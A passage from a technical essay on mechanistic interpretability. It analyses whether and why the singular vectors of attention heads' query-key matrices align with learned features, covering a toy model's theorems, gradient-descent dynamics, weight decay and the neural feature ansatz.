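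The example also affects how much one can conclude from a toy head that learned its attention pattern from a task instead of having it set by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) gave a head 16 tokens, each carrying one of ten labels and two hidden variables. A separate query token carried the same hidden variables as one of the 16, and the head had to find that token and output its label. Fixed random maps, different for the query and the keys, turned the variables into activations, so the features could not move. There was no reconstruction loss.

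Each hidden variable had several independent components. When the head had at least as many dimensions as components in total, each component in the query interacted mainly with its counterpart in the keys. With fewer dimensions, the head mixed components. So a head can learn to respond to particular feature pairs from prediction error alone. This partly addresses the concern about the hand-set targets in Franco and colleagues' model.

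But a clean one-to-one pattern of interactions doesn't imply that the singular vectors match the features. The 60° head has a perfectly clean pattern, yet the cosine between its singular vectors and the features is only 0.707. Lee and colleagues also used a matching task, like that of the heads Franco and Crovella treated as an exception. If all components matter equally in that task, the head's interactions are close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which any rotation of the components leaves unchanged. Lee and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that a head can learn feature pairs, but not that its singular vectors align with them.

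### Why right angles might need the reconstruction loss

The attention loss constrains the features when there are more of them than dimensions, even though it doesn't favour right angles in the 60° example. The toy run has 20 features in ten dimensions and one pair of interest. To meet the targets exactly, Ωw₂ must have an inner product of 1 with w₁ and 0 with each of the other 19 features. Those 19 features must therefore lie in the nine-dimensional subspace orthogonal to Ωw₂, and w₁ must lie outside it. By the same reasoning on the key side, w₂ must lie outside the span of the other features. This generalises the earlier point that a feature of interest can't keep an opposite partner, and neither point is in the paper.

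The attention loss pushes each feature of interest out of the span of the other features. It doesn't determine the angle between the feature and that span, because Ω can compensate for any angle above zero, as in the shear example in the background section.

The reconstruction loss, by contrast, depends on the inner products between features, which a shear changes. Once w₁ is outside the span of the others, turning it until it is perpendicular to them removes its interference with them without changing their overlaps with each other. For independent features, this should reduce the reconstruction error, and Ω can adjust to keep the attention error the same.

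This argument gives the reconstruction loss a real role, but it only concerns where the combined loss is lowest. Something else in training, such as the optimiser, could still produce right angles without a reconstruction loss. Franco and colleagues don't report a run that leaves out the reconstruction loss while the features remain free to move.

### What Theorem 3 proves

Franco and colleagues offer Theorem 3 as their proof that penalising interference makes features orthogonal. It reverses the roles in Theorem 1, so the head's weights are fixed and the features can move. There are two query features, x₁ and x₂, and two key features, y₁ and y₂, all of length 1. The fixed matrix is

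Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ, with σ₁ > σ₂ > 0.

The first pair has already aligned, so x₁ = u₁ and y₁ = v₁. The second pair is free.

The head always chooses between the keys y₁ and y₂, so its attention depends only on the gap between their two scores. The gap is x₁ᵀΩ(y₁ − y₂) when the query is x₁, and x₂ᵀΩ(y₁ − y₂) when the query is x₂. Each gap has a target value. The loss to be minimised is the cross-entropy for the two queries plus a penalty on the overlap of the key features:

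(λ/2)(y₁ᵀy₂)².

Here λ is the weight of the overlap penalty, whereas in the toy model it is the weight of the attention loss.

The proof compares the optimal pair (x₂, y₂) with any pair whose y₂ is orthogonal to y₁, for which the penalty is zero. If the orthogonal pair's cross-entropy exceeds the minimum by E, the overlap at the optimum is at most √(2E/λ). A heavier penalty tightens this bound. If an orthogonal pair achieves the minimum cross-entropy, then E = 0 and the optimal y₂ must be exactly orthogonal to y₁.

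The condition for exact orthogonality contains much of the conclusion, because it requires an orthogonal arrangement to be among the best for the attention loss alone. The penalty can then only break ties between that arrangement and others that are equally good.

For the natural choice of target there is no tie to break, as a short check that is not in the paper shows. Since x₁ = u₁ and y₁ = v₁, the gap for the first query is

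x₁ᵀΩ(y₁ − y₂) = σ₁v₁ᵀ(v₁ − y₂) = σ₁(1 − y₁ᵀy₂).

The obvious target for the gap is σ₁, because the gap would equal σ₁ if the second pair were also aligned, with y₂ = v₂. The gap equals σ₁ only if y₁ᵀy₂ = 0, so the attention term favours orthogonality even when λ = 0. For example, with σ₁ = 2, the target puts 88% of the attention on y₁. An overlap of 0.5 lowers this to 73% and an overlap of −0.5 raises it to 95%, and both are errors even without a reconstruction term.

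If the target gap differs from σ₁, the first query's attention term favours some overlap, which the reconstruction penalty counteracts. But then the theorem generally gives only the bound, not exact orthogonality. The theorem doesn't show in either case that the penalty is needed to make the features orthogonal.

The query features are different, because the theorem doesn't penalise their overlap and the attention term doesn't always rule it out. Let σ₁ = 2, σ₂ = 1 and y₂ = v₂, with a target gap of −1 for the second query. The aligned choice x₂ = u₂ meets this target, but so does x₂ = −0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂, which has an overlap of −0.8 with x₁. A penalty on query overlap would exclude the second solution. A third key that scores zero with every query would also exclude it, because each score would then have to be right, not only the difference between two. The paper doesn't include this part of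 the check either.

The attention term can enforce orthogonality in Theorem 3 only because Ω is fixed. In the 60° example, where Ω was free, the head met its targets exactly despite the overlap. Franco and colleagues' hypothesis depends on Ω being free, since they argue that the singular vectors can shift to let features become orthogonal without harming attention. By fixing Ω, the theorem excludes the case in which a separate reconstruction penalty would be necessary.

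Franco and colleagues found that the features tended to move after their singular vectors in the training run they followed. They interpret this as the reconstruction effect described by Theorem 3. But if Ω has nearly stopped changing by the time the features move, the attention loss alone could move them in the same way.

### What the reconstruction loss favours

The squared penalty in Theorem 3 is also a poor substitute for the toy model's actual reconstruction loss because it is the same for overlaps of −1 and +1. The actual network tolerates negative overlaps because of its ReLU, and without a head it forms opposed pairs, the arrangement with the highest penalty. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) similarly treats positive overlaps as the harmful kind because they are more likely to create false activations.

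The losses may therefore divide the work less neatly than the hypothesis suggests. In the toy model, the attention loss separates a feature of interest from its opposite partner, since the reconstruction loss alone would leave the pair in place. The reconstruction loss more plausibly sets the remaining angles, once the attention loss has pushed the feature out of the others' span.

Correlated features raise a more serious problem, because even positive overlap between them can reduce the reconstruction error. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU network on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia. The network gave overlapping directions to words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas". The presence of "December" then raised the network's estimate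 for "Christmas", which usually made that estimate more accurate.

In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters, but with 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker. Clear clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. They explain this by comparing how large the weights must be in two solutions. If the network stores features separately and filters the interference with a ReLU, each direction must have a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of features. A solution that uses the correlations needs a sum of only about the number of dimensions.

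A smaller experiment used 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, so neighbours on the ring overlapped. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposed pairs, and with 12 it made them all orthogonal. The same reconstruction loss therefore favours different geometries depending on the correlations and the number of dimensions.

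These results fit poorly with the suggestion that correlated features tend to be almost orthogonal, which Franco and Crovella relied on. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from Elhage and colleagues' experiments to the structure of the data. In those experiments, the correlated features still varied substantially in every direction, so compressing a pair would have made its members indistinguishable. In real text, a few directions capture much of the variation, and the network can exploit that.

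Franco and colleagues' toy features occur independently, so their runs don't test correlated features. If the reconstruction account also holds for language models, singular vectors should align less closely with features that often occur together. A head might respond to "December" and "Christmas" as separate features without having a singular vector that matches either, because later layers can recover both words well enough from overlapping directions.

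## Account two: the optimiser learns one direction at a time

In the run that Franco and colleagues followed in detail, the four pairs aligned one after another, starting with the one that had the highest target. The division of labour between the losses doesn't explain this sequence, because it concerns only where training ends up.

A second account attributes the order to the optimiser. Training adjusts W_Q and W_K rather than their product Ω, and gradient descent on a product of two matrices behaves differently from gradient descent on a single matrix. If the weights start small, the product gains its large singular values one at a time. Weight decay then removes directions that do too little to reduce the loss. On this account, Ω should end up with a few large singular values, learned in order of strength, under almost any loss.

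### A single score strength

The simplest possible head has one query weight q and one key weight k, so its Ω is the single number σ = qk. Suppose the target is s and the loss is half the squared error, ½(s − σ)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

dq/dt = k(s − σ) and dk/dt = q(s − σ).

Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, so small weights grow slowly and speed up as they grow. By the product rule, σ changes at the rate (q² + k²)(s − σ). If q = k, this becomes

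dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

While σ is small it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, so a higher target means faster growth. From a starting value σ₀, it reaches half the target at time

t = ln((s − σ₀)/σ₀) / (2s).

The equation is standard, but we calculated the numbers below ourselves, using the four targets from Franco and colleagues' parameter sweeps and σ₀ = 0.001.

| Target s | Time to reach half the target | Progress when the first is at half |
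|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.210 | 50% |
| 21 | 0.237 | 24% |
| 18 | 0.272 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.321 | 4% |

The highest target is only 1.6 times the lowest, yet the weakest strength has barely started when the strongest is halfway.

If training adjusted σ directly instead of through q and k, σ would change at the rate s − σ. Every strength starting from zero would reach half its target at t = ln 2, regardless of the target's size. So in this example the order comes entirely from the product of q and k.

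Learning one direction at a time also depends on small starting weights. If q starts at 10 and k at 0, q² + k² stays between 100 and 111 while σ rises to 24, so all four strengths approach their targets at nearly the same relative speed.

### From one number to a matrix

The same behaviour appears in linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys the theory for such networks trained on squared error. A network that starts with weights near zero learns the singular values of the relation between inputs and outputs one at a time, from largest to smallest. The loss stays almost flat for long stretches and drops sharply whenever the network learns another singular value. During the flat stretches the weights are near saddle points, where the gradient is zero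 but the loss can still fall in some direction. With larger starting weights, the network learns all the singular values together, and faster.

The assumption that q = k also has a matrix version. In the one-number case, q² and k² change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. For a full head, the matrix

W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ

stays constant under gradient descent with very small steps, provided the loss depends on the two matrices only through Ω. If both start near zero, the difference remains near zero, and W_Q and W_K keep nearly the same singular values throughout training.

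This balance doesn't depend on the loss, and neither does the pattern of early growth. When Ω is close to zero, the gradient of any smooth loss with respect to Ω is nearly constant. If the negative gradient has singular values g₁, g₂ and so on, the part of Ω along its kth pair of singular vectors eventually grows like exp(2gₖt). If g₂ is half of g₁, the second part has grown only about 32-fold by the time the first has grown a thousandfold. Small weights therefore turn a modest difference in the gradient into a large difference in Ω. The later stages are harder to generalise because the gradient changes as Ω grows. The clean one-by-one order comes from the theory for squared error.

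### The prediction and the toy run

For targets of 24 and 21, the one-number formula predicts that the second strength takes 1.13 times as long as the first. In Franco and colleagues' run, the first left singular vector settled near step 1,500 and the second kept moving until about step 4,000, a ratio of 2.7. The order agrees with the formula but the spacing doesn't. (This comparison is our own.)

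The targets of 24 and 21 are an assumption, since Franco and colleagues describe this run's targets only as linearly declining. But no other choice would close the gap. If four positive targets fall in equal steps, the second must be more than two-thirds of the first, so the formula gives a ratio below 1.5.

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different events. A singular vector can settle before or after its singular value reaches half its final size. The learning rate also falls during the run, making later updates smaller, but correcting for this changes the comparison too little to matter much. If the cosine schedule spans all 10,000 steps and ends at zero, the learning rates up to step 4,000 add up to 2.4 times the total up to step 1,500, compared with a ratio of 2.7 between the step counts.

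The softmax also changes the dynamics, though on its own it should make the head learn the pairs at more similar speeds. In the earlier example, with both features at strength 0.5, a target of 24 corresponds to 99% of the attention, and a target of 21 would correspond to 98%. An untrained head gives about 25%, so the two errors are almost equal, whereas under squared error they would differ by the ratio of 24 to 21. Inputs that contain several pairs of interest could have the opposite effect, because a key with the stronger pair takes attention away from a key with the weaker one.

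AdamW complicates the prediction further by dividing each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. In the extreme case, every weight moves at the same speed, however large or small its gradient is. All four strengths would then grow at the same rate, and the one with the lowest target would reach its halfway point first. This extreme case doesn't describe a real head, which spreads each singular direction over many weights, but the formula still can't guarantee the observed order under AdamW.

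The long delay probably occurs because the features change direction during training. The query feature of the first pair hardly changed direction during the run, so the first singular vector could settle on a nearly fixed direction. The query feature of the second pair turned abruptly after step 4,000. The one-number model has no directions, so it can't represent this difference.

### Weight decay and the sum of singular values

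Weight decay is often written as an extra term in the loss, (μ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and μ sets the strength of the decay. In the one-number case the term is μ(q² + k²)/2. This is at least μqk, with equality when q = k, so the smallest penalty for a strength σ = qk is μσ.

The same holds for matrices. Many pairs W_Q and W_K produce the same Ω, and the cheapest of them has a cost of

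μ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

The sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm. One of the pairs with the smallest weight-decay penalty for a given product is W_Q = Σ^½Uᵀ and W_K = Σ^½Vᵀ, which splits each singular value equally between the two matrices. Gradient descent also moves towards an equal split, because weight decay makes the difference W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ shrink exponentially. A penalty on the separate weights therefore acts as a penalty on the singular values of their product.

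This penalty removes weak directions completely. With the squared-error loss from before, the best strength is s − μ if s is greater than μ, and zero otherwise. A penalty of the same form on the entries of Ω would shrink every strength by the same factor, to s/(1 + μ), so it would not remove any direction.

| Target strength | Decay on W_Q and W_K, μ = 2 | Decay on Ω itself, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
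| 10 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The sum of singular values can also depend on the angles between features. In the earlier example with targets of 2 and 1, it is 4 when the features are 60° apart and 3 when they are at right angles, so weight decay may affect orthogonality as well as rank. (This comparison is our own.)

The effect of weight decay depends on its strength and on the length of training. AdamW applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient, so it is only approximately equivalent to a penalty on singular values. With a coefficient of 0.01, a common default, and a learning rate that falls from 0.001 to zero along a cosine curve, decay shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by only about 5% over 10,000 steps. Franco and colleagues don't give their coefficient, but if it was 0.01, weight decay could hardly explain why Ω developed one large singular value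 in their simplest run.

The attention loss explains that result more easily. The target contained only one pair and the toy tokens covered all ten dimensions, so any leftover random part of Ω produced wrong scores, and the loss pushed it towards zero. In a language model, some directions may hardly appear in the activations. The gradient then leaves the corresponding part of Ω almost unchanged, and weight decay can shrink it over a long training run.

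Weight changes can also be low-rank without an explicit penalty. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*, compare a linear network with three nonlinear ones, including a vision transformer trained on small photographs. They track the change in the second-to-last layer's weights from their starting values. In each network, only a small share of the singular values of this change grew much during training.

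The result doesn't carry over directly to Ω. A low-rank change added to random starting weights leaves many small singular values in place, and their singular vectors may be unrelated to features. The second-to-last layer is also not a product of query and key weights. Balzano and colleagues write that the mathematical theory of how low rank emerges is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks, despite plentiful evidence from nonlinear networks.

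### Softmax attention without weight decay

Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) show theoretically, in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, that training attention favours a small nuclear norm even when the loss contains no penalty. They analyse a single head that classifies sequences into two classes. The head compares a query with each token, averages the tokens according to the attention weights, and applies a fixed linear readout. In each sequence, one token gives the strongest evidence for the correct class, so it is the best one to attend to.

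The loss can approach its lowest possible value but never reach it, because a softmax always leaves a little attention on the other tokens. The weights therefore keep growing. W, the product of the key and query matrices, plays the role of Ω here. To identify the direction of this growth, Sheen and colleagues rescale W so that the best token's score exceeds every other token's by at least 1 in every sequence. They prove that the rescaled W approaches the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that meet this condition. Earlier work had found that training W as a single matrix minimises the sum of its squared entries instead.

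To illustrate the difference with our own example, suppose W is diagonal with entries β₁ and β₂, and fitting the data requires β₁ + 0.8β₂ to be at least 1. Minimising the nuclear norm gives β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, so the head uses only the more effective direction. Minimising the sum of squares gives β₁ ≈ 0.61 and β₂ ≈ 0.49, so the head uses both.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that some W can separate the best token from the others in every sequence, that all the other tokens are equally uninformative, and that the rescaled W converges. The main result covers only diagonal query and key matrices, which fix the singular vectors of W to the coordinate axes, so training can change only the singular values.

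Sheen and colleagues extend the result to general matrices, but only if the singular vectors match features of the data at the start and the data meets further conditions. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a head tends to use few directions, but it can't explain how those directions come to match features, because that match is one of its assumptions.

### Attention patterns learned in stages

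In experiments, small transformers also learn in order of importance. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12. They divided these 12 positions into three groups of four and gave each group a different influence on the next token. A one-layer transformer with three heads then learned to predict the sequences.

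All three heads began with uniform attention. By step 60, all three attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to its own group. The predictions changed in the same order. They first resembled those of a model given only the most recent four positions, which formed the most influential group, then those of a model given eight, and finally those of a model given all 12.

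The stages depended on how much the groups differed in influence. When all three groups were equally influential, the model learned one first and then the other two together. When the differences were small, it went through three stages, but they overlapped. Smaller starting weights slowed learning. When the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and learned only the first pattern. Training on fewer sequences also reduced the number of stages. With 600 sequences, the model attended mainly to the two most influential groups and gave little weight to the third. A model can therefore end up using only a few patterns because its useful training stops before it learns the rest.

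Yüksel and colleagues report that the same progression appears with different optimisers, which partly eases the concern about AdamW. They also explain it mathematically for a simplified regression task. In that task, heads that start almost identical first converge on the strongest pattern together, and then one head leaves it while the others compensate.

One of their ablations complicates this account, however. Replacing the product of query and key weights with a single matrix did not significantly change the stages, which should have disappeared if they came only from multiplying W_Q by W_K. They probably remained because each head still multiplies its attention pattern by a value matrix, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. In the simplified task, the dynamics are those of a tensor factorisation, in which several sets of weights multiply one another.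 Learning in stages may therefore be common in transformers even if the query–key product isn't its main cause. Franco and colleagues' toy head has no value matrix, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

A head can also learn a simple attention pattern that doesn't correspond to any single singular direction. In their theoretical construction, Yüksel and colleagues give each position its own coordinate. A head that always looks a fixed number of positions back then needs about one singular value for every position, all of them equal, so its query–key matrix has high rank and its individual singular vectors are arbitrary. The stages they describe are therefore evidence about the order in which heads learn what to attend to, and only indirect evidence about the singular values within a head.

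### Why the optimiser can't choose the features

Gradient descent has no preferred directions in activation space. Rotating all the activations, and the starting weights to match, rotates every later training step in the same way and leaves the attention scores unchanged. This holds with weight decay too, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights. The distribution of random starting weights is also usually the same in every direction. So the data or the loss must make a singular vector point towards one feature instead of another. AdamW is a partial exception because it rescales each coordinate separately, but this could only favour the coordinate axes, and features need not lie along them.

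The account therefore predicts that a head learns a few directions in order, but not which ones. Two theoretical studies show how the data can determine those directions.

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a head that has to learn one direction. The query and key weights are the same vector w, so the head scores each pair of tokens with the matrix wwᵀ, whose only singular direction is w. The tokens are independent Gaussian vectors with d components, and the correct output depends only on their components along a hidden direction. Training minimises squared error, uses each example once, and keeps the length of w fixed.

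Training has two phases. At the start, w is random and its cosine with the hidden direction is around 1/√d, the chance level from the background section. Escaping this state takes most of the training because the loss is almost flat there. Once w has a modest overlap with the hidden direction, the two align exponentially fast.

The length of the escape depends on how the output relates to the hidden direction. If the output is the product of two tokens' components along that direction, the number of examples needed grows like d(ln d)². If the simplest relation in the data is of order n, with n at least 3, the number grows like dⁿ⁻¹. Ignoring constant factors, d = 768 gives about 34,000 examples for the product and 590,000 for n = 3. Chance overlaps are much larger in the toy model's ten dimensions, so this kind of escape should be much shorter there.

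The plateau here has a different cause from the one in the formula for σ, where the strength had to grow from almost nothing. Here the length of w is fixed and only its direction changes. A real head may have to both grow in strength and change direction. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that a singular vector turns towards a direction that matters, which Sheen and colleagues had to assume. But Arnaboldi and colleagues consider only one such direction, with inputs spread evenly over the space, as in the isotropic case of Franco and colleagues' Theorem 1. If positional information is added to the tokens, w may align with that information instead of the hidden direction.

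Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, show how the data can set the order in which a head learns several directions. Their head has no softmax. It receives example input-output pairs from a linear rule and predicts the output for a new input. The rules come from two families, each confined to its own subspace, and the subspaces share some directions. The query and key matrices start as the same small multiple of the identity, which favours no direction.

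Kwon and colleagues prove that the head learns the shared directions first. A small example, which isn't in their paper, shows why. Suppose each family uses eight directions, four of them shared with the other family, with a variance of 1/8 along each. If training draws equally from both families, the average variance is 1/8 along each shared direction and 1/16 along each of the others. The shared directions therefore provide a stronger signal, and growth from small weights amplifies the difference.

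Once the head has learned the shared directions, it learns the others quickly. Training on both families also makes the initial plateau shorter than training on a single broad family that covers the same 12 directions. Kwon and colleagues found the shorter plateau in a GPT-2 model too, so it doesn't depend on removing the softmax.

The four shared directions in the example have the same variance, so nothing in the data distinguishes them, and the head learns only the subspace they span. If several features had equal effects on a head's loss, small starting weights and weight decay would not separate them either.

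## Account three: singular vectors follow activation and gradient statistics

In the optimiser account, the directions a head learns depend on the data, and a third account suggests how. Each training step changes a layer's weights by a product of activations and gradients, so the weights may come to reflect the averages of both. The singular vectors would then lie along the directions in which activations vary most or to which the output is most sensitive. Such a direction could be a single feature, or one that many features partly align with but that represents no concept of its own.

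### The neural feature ansatz

The best-known version of this idea comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. Take a layer with weight matrix W and input h, and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to h. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution) states that in a trained network

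WᵀW ∝ average of ggᵀ over the training data.

The right singular vectors of W are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, and the squared singular values of W are the corresponding eigenvalues. So if the ansatz holds, the input directions that the layer amplifies most are those in which a small change would most affect the network's output.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks. After subtracting the initial weights, they found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two sides of the ansatz. They proved the ansatz only in restricted settings, such as training on a single example with all weights starting at zero.

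A direction that strongly influences a network's output doesn't always represent the concept one expects. One of their networks classified photographs by whether the person wore lipstick, with 91% accuracy. Replacing the lips in every photograph with one person's lips lowered its accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) narrowed the claim in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that in linear networks with L layers, WᵀW for the first layer is proportional to the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. The power changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, so the directions stay the same. More seriously, they constructed nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily closely and still violate the ansatz.

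### Why the match can be automatic

Applying the ansatz to an attention head is our own step. The gradient of the score rᵀΩs with respect to the query r is Ωs, so its average outer product is

ΩE[ssᵀ]Ωᵀ,

where E denotes the average over keys. If the keys are isotropic, E[ssᵀ] is a multiple of the identity and the whole expression is proportional to ΩΩᵀ. The eigenvectors of ΩΩᵀ are the left singular vectors of Ω. The match therefore holds for any Ω, including the random one at the start of training, and whatever the feature directions are. It can't explain why singular vectors align with features.

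The forum user kh raised a similar objection to the original ansatz in *A thread into which I’ll occasionally post notes on some ML(?) papers*. By the chain rule, g equals Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the layer's output, so W appears on both sides of the ansatz and cancels if it is invertible. The ansatz then only requires the output-side gradients to be isotropic, which doesn't single out any particular W.

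In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) measured how much of the match is automatic. They write the average as WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of the output-side gradients. In one trained network, K was far from the identity, yet the correlation was 0.93. When they replaced K's eigenvectors with random ones but kept its eigenvalues, the correlation fell to 0.53. So a correlation of 0.53 was automatic, and training raised it to 0.93 by aligning K with W.

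In a head, E[ssᵀ] takes the place of K. Suppose Ω is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the two key coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The average outer product then has first row (4, 1.6) and second row (1.6, 1), and its leading eigenvector is 23° away from the first left singular vector. In general, if the singular values are distinct, the match requires the key's components along different right singular vectors to be uncorrelated. When the head has as many dimensions as the activations, this means that the right singular vectors are the principal axes of the keys, the directions that principal component analysis would find. (Both the example and the condition are our own.)

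A match that isn't automatic would therefore link singular vectors to principal axes, which aren't necessarily features. For example, if two equally common features are 60° apart, one principal axis lies halfway between them and the other is perpendicular to it, so neither feature lies on an axis.

Beaglehole and colleagues also tested a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, treating the query, key and value matrices as separate layers. The changes in the weights since the start of training fitted the ansatz better than the full weights did, especially early on. These results can carry over to Ω under the balance condition from the previous section. If W_QW_Qᵀ = W_KW_Kᵀ, then

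ΩᵀΩ = W_KᵀW_QW_QᵀW_K = (W_KᵀW_K)²,

so W_K and Ω have the same right singular vectors. Without balance they can differ.

### An exact relation under weight decay

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with a relation that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. At that point the gradient of the loss with respect to W cancels the decay term μW. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

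WᵀW = −(1/μ) × average of (∇ₕℓ)hᵀ,

where ∇ₕℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. This average pairs gradients with activations, whereas the ansatz uses gradients alone.

They also built a case where the two disagree. The network had to learn τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with τ = 0.02, and almost every training input was (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the output is sensitive only to the first two coordinates, so these dominate the average gradient. But fitting x₃x₄ takes most of the network's weight, even though that term matters only on rare inputs. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the ansatz's prediction was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the exact relation.

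For a head, the same reasoning gives a condition on the singular vectors themselves. (The derivation is ours.) Let pⱼ be the head's attention to key sⱼ and tⱼ the target attention, and define

A = average of r(Σⱼ (tⱼ − pⱼ)sⱼ)ᵀ.

This matrix pairs each query with the keys that receive too little or too much attention, and it equals the negative gradient of the attention loss with respect to Ω. If W_Q and W_K have converged under weight decay of strength μ, every singular pair of Ω with a nonzero singular value satisfies

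Avₖ = μuₖ and Aᵀuₖ = μvₖ.

The head's singular pairs are therefore also singular pairs of A, an average over activations and attention errors, as this account proposes. But they all have the same singular value μ in A, so A determines only the subspace they span, not the individual vectors.

It also applies only at the end of training. In image classifiers with five hidden layers, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sides of their relation was weak for most of training, then rose sharply to near perfect. Language model training usually stops before the weights settle, so saved checkpoints may not satisfy the relation.

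### Weights, activations and gradients together

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that three matrices become proportional on each side of a layer: the average outer product of the activations, the average outer product of the gradients, and the weight matrix times its own transpose (WᵀW on the input side, WWᵀ on the output side). If so, the right singular vectors of W are the principal axes of its input.

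In their explanation, random variation in the gradients keeps enlarging the activations in the directions where gradients are large, while weight decay shrinks them. Once the two effects balance, activations vary most in the directions where gradients vary most. Stronger weight decay improved the alignment in their experiments.

Ziyin and colleagues show that if all the relations in the full hypothesis hold exactly, the nonzero singular values of W are equal, so the layer only rotates the part of its input that it keeps. Individual singular vectors are then arbitrary and can't each mark a feature. By contrast, the toy head of Franco and colleagues ended up with unequal singular values in the order of its targets.

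Ziyin and colleagues don't expect all the relations to hold in every layer. They predict that when some fail, the eigenvalues of the matrices are related by powers, which allows distinct singular vectors. They trained a six-layer transformer with eight heads per layer on web text and compared the activations and gradients at each head's output. The activations and gradients aligned more closely than the outputs of different heads did with one another. The eigenvalues for activations and gradients were related by a power of about 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in the later ones.

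These measurements concern what a head writes, whereas Ω determines where the head attends. The theory also covers only fully connected layers and mainly describes the end of training. It makes the link between weights and activation statistics plausible for transformers but does not test that link on query–key matrices.

### Early weights from the first gradients

The start of training is easier to analyse because small weights make the gradients simple. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) derives formulas for the early weights of an attention-only transformer trained to predict the next token in ordinary text. In the model, each token has its own coordinate, and a single matrix replaces W_QᵀW_K.

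The formulas use three statistics of the text: which words directly follow one another, which words tend to follow the same words, and which words occur earlier in the context of others. The first term of the output matrix is B, the table of which words directly follow one another. The value matrix combines B with the context statistics. The query–key matrix starts as a multiple of a matrix Q, which combines all three statistics and measures how well one word predicts what comes after another.

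The query–key matrix also grows much more slowly than the others. For one layer, sequences of 100 tokens and five steps at a learning rate of 0.01, which the theorem allows, we calculate that the output matrix is about 0.05 times B, while the factors for the value and query–key matrices are 0.001 and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem's error bound for the query–key matrix is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, over a thousand times the factor that multiplies Q, so the bound doesn't show that Q dominates unless Q is very large. Experiments provide stronger evidence. Im and colleagues report that the trained weights match their formulas closely, even beyond the early stage.

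If the formula is right, the first singular vectors of a query–key matrix are those of Q. They probably mix many words and give frequent ones more weight, since the statistics depend directly on word frequencies. The formula is the same for every layer, so all layers should begin with the same singular vectors and specialise later.

The same approach gives a more specific answer for the toy head. (This calculation is our own.) Suppose Ω starts at zero and one pair is of interest, feature 1 in the query and feature 2 in the key, with a low target. Suppose also that features occur independently and that the keys are independent of the query. The negative gradient with respect to Ω is then approximately proportional to

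(v w₁ + a r̄)w₂ᵀ,

where a and v are the mean and variance of a feature's strength and r̄ is the average query activation. If Ω grows from small weights, its first singular pair should approach the two vectors in this product.

The key-side singular vector is exactly the feature w₂, however unevenly the features are spread. The average activation shifts the query-side singular vector away from w₁. This difference arises because the softmax cancels any component shared by all keys, but not one shared by all queries.

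With the toy model's default feature probability, a is 0.26 and v is 0.106. For 20 random feature directions of equal length, the r̄ term is typically about three times as long as the w₁ term, so the left singular vector would start out closer to the average activation than to its feature. If the features form opposed pairs of equal length, r̄ is zero, so the r̄ term vanishes and this doesn't happen.

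This is the clearest way I can see for a crowded direction to enter a head. The average activation has no such influence at the minimum in Theorem 1, so further training should remove the average activation from the singular vector. The calculation suggests that crowded directions are more likely early in training, and more likely among left singular vectors than right ones.

### How much unevenness Theorem 2 allows

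At the other end of training, Theorem 1 says that a head with one pair of interest has the whitened feature Σ_X⁻¹x₁ as its left singular vector. Franco and colleagues' Theorem 2 bounds how far this vector can be from x₁ when the features are slightly anisotropic. They write

Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X)

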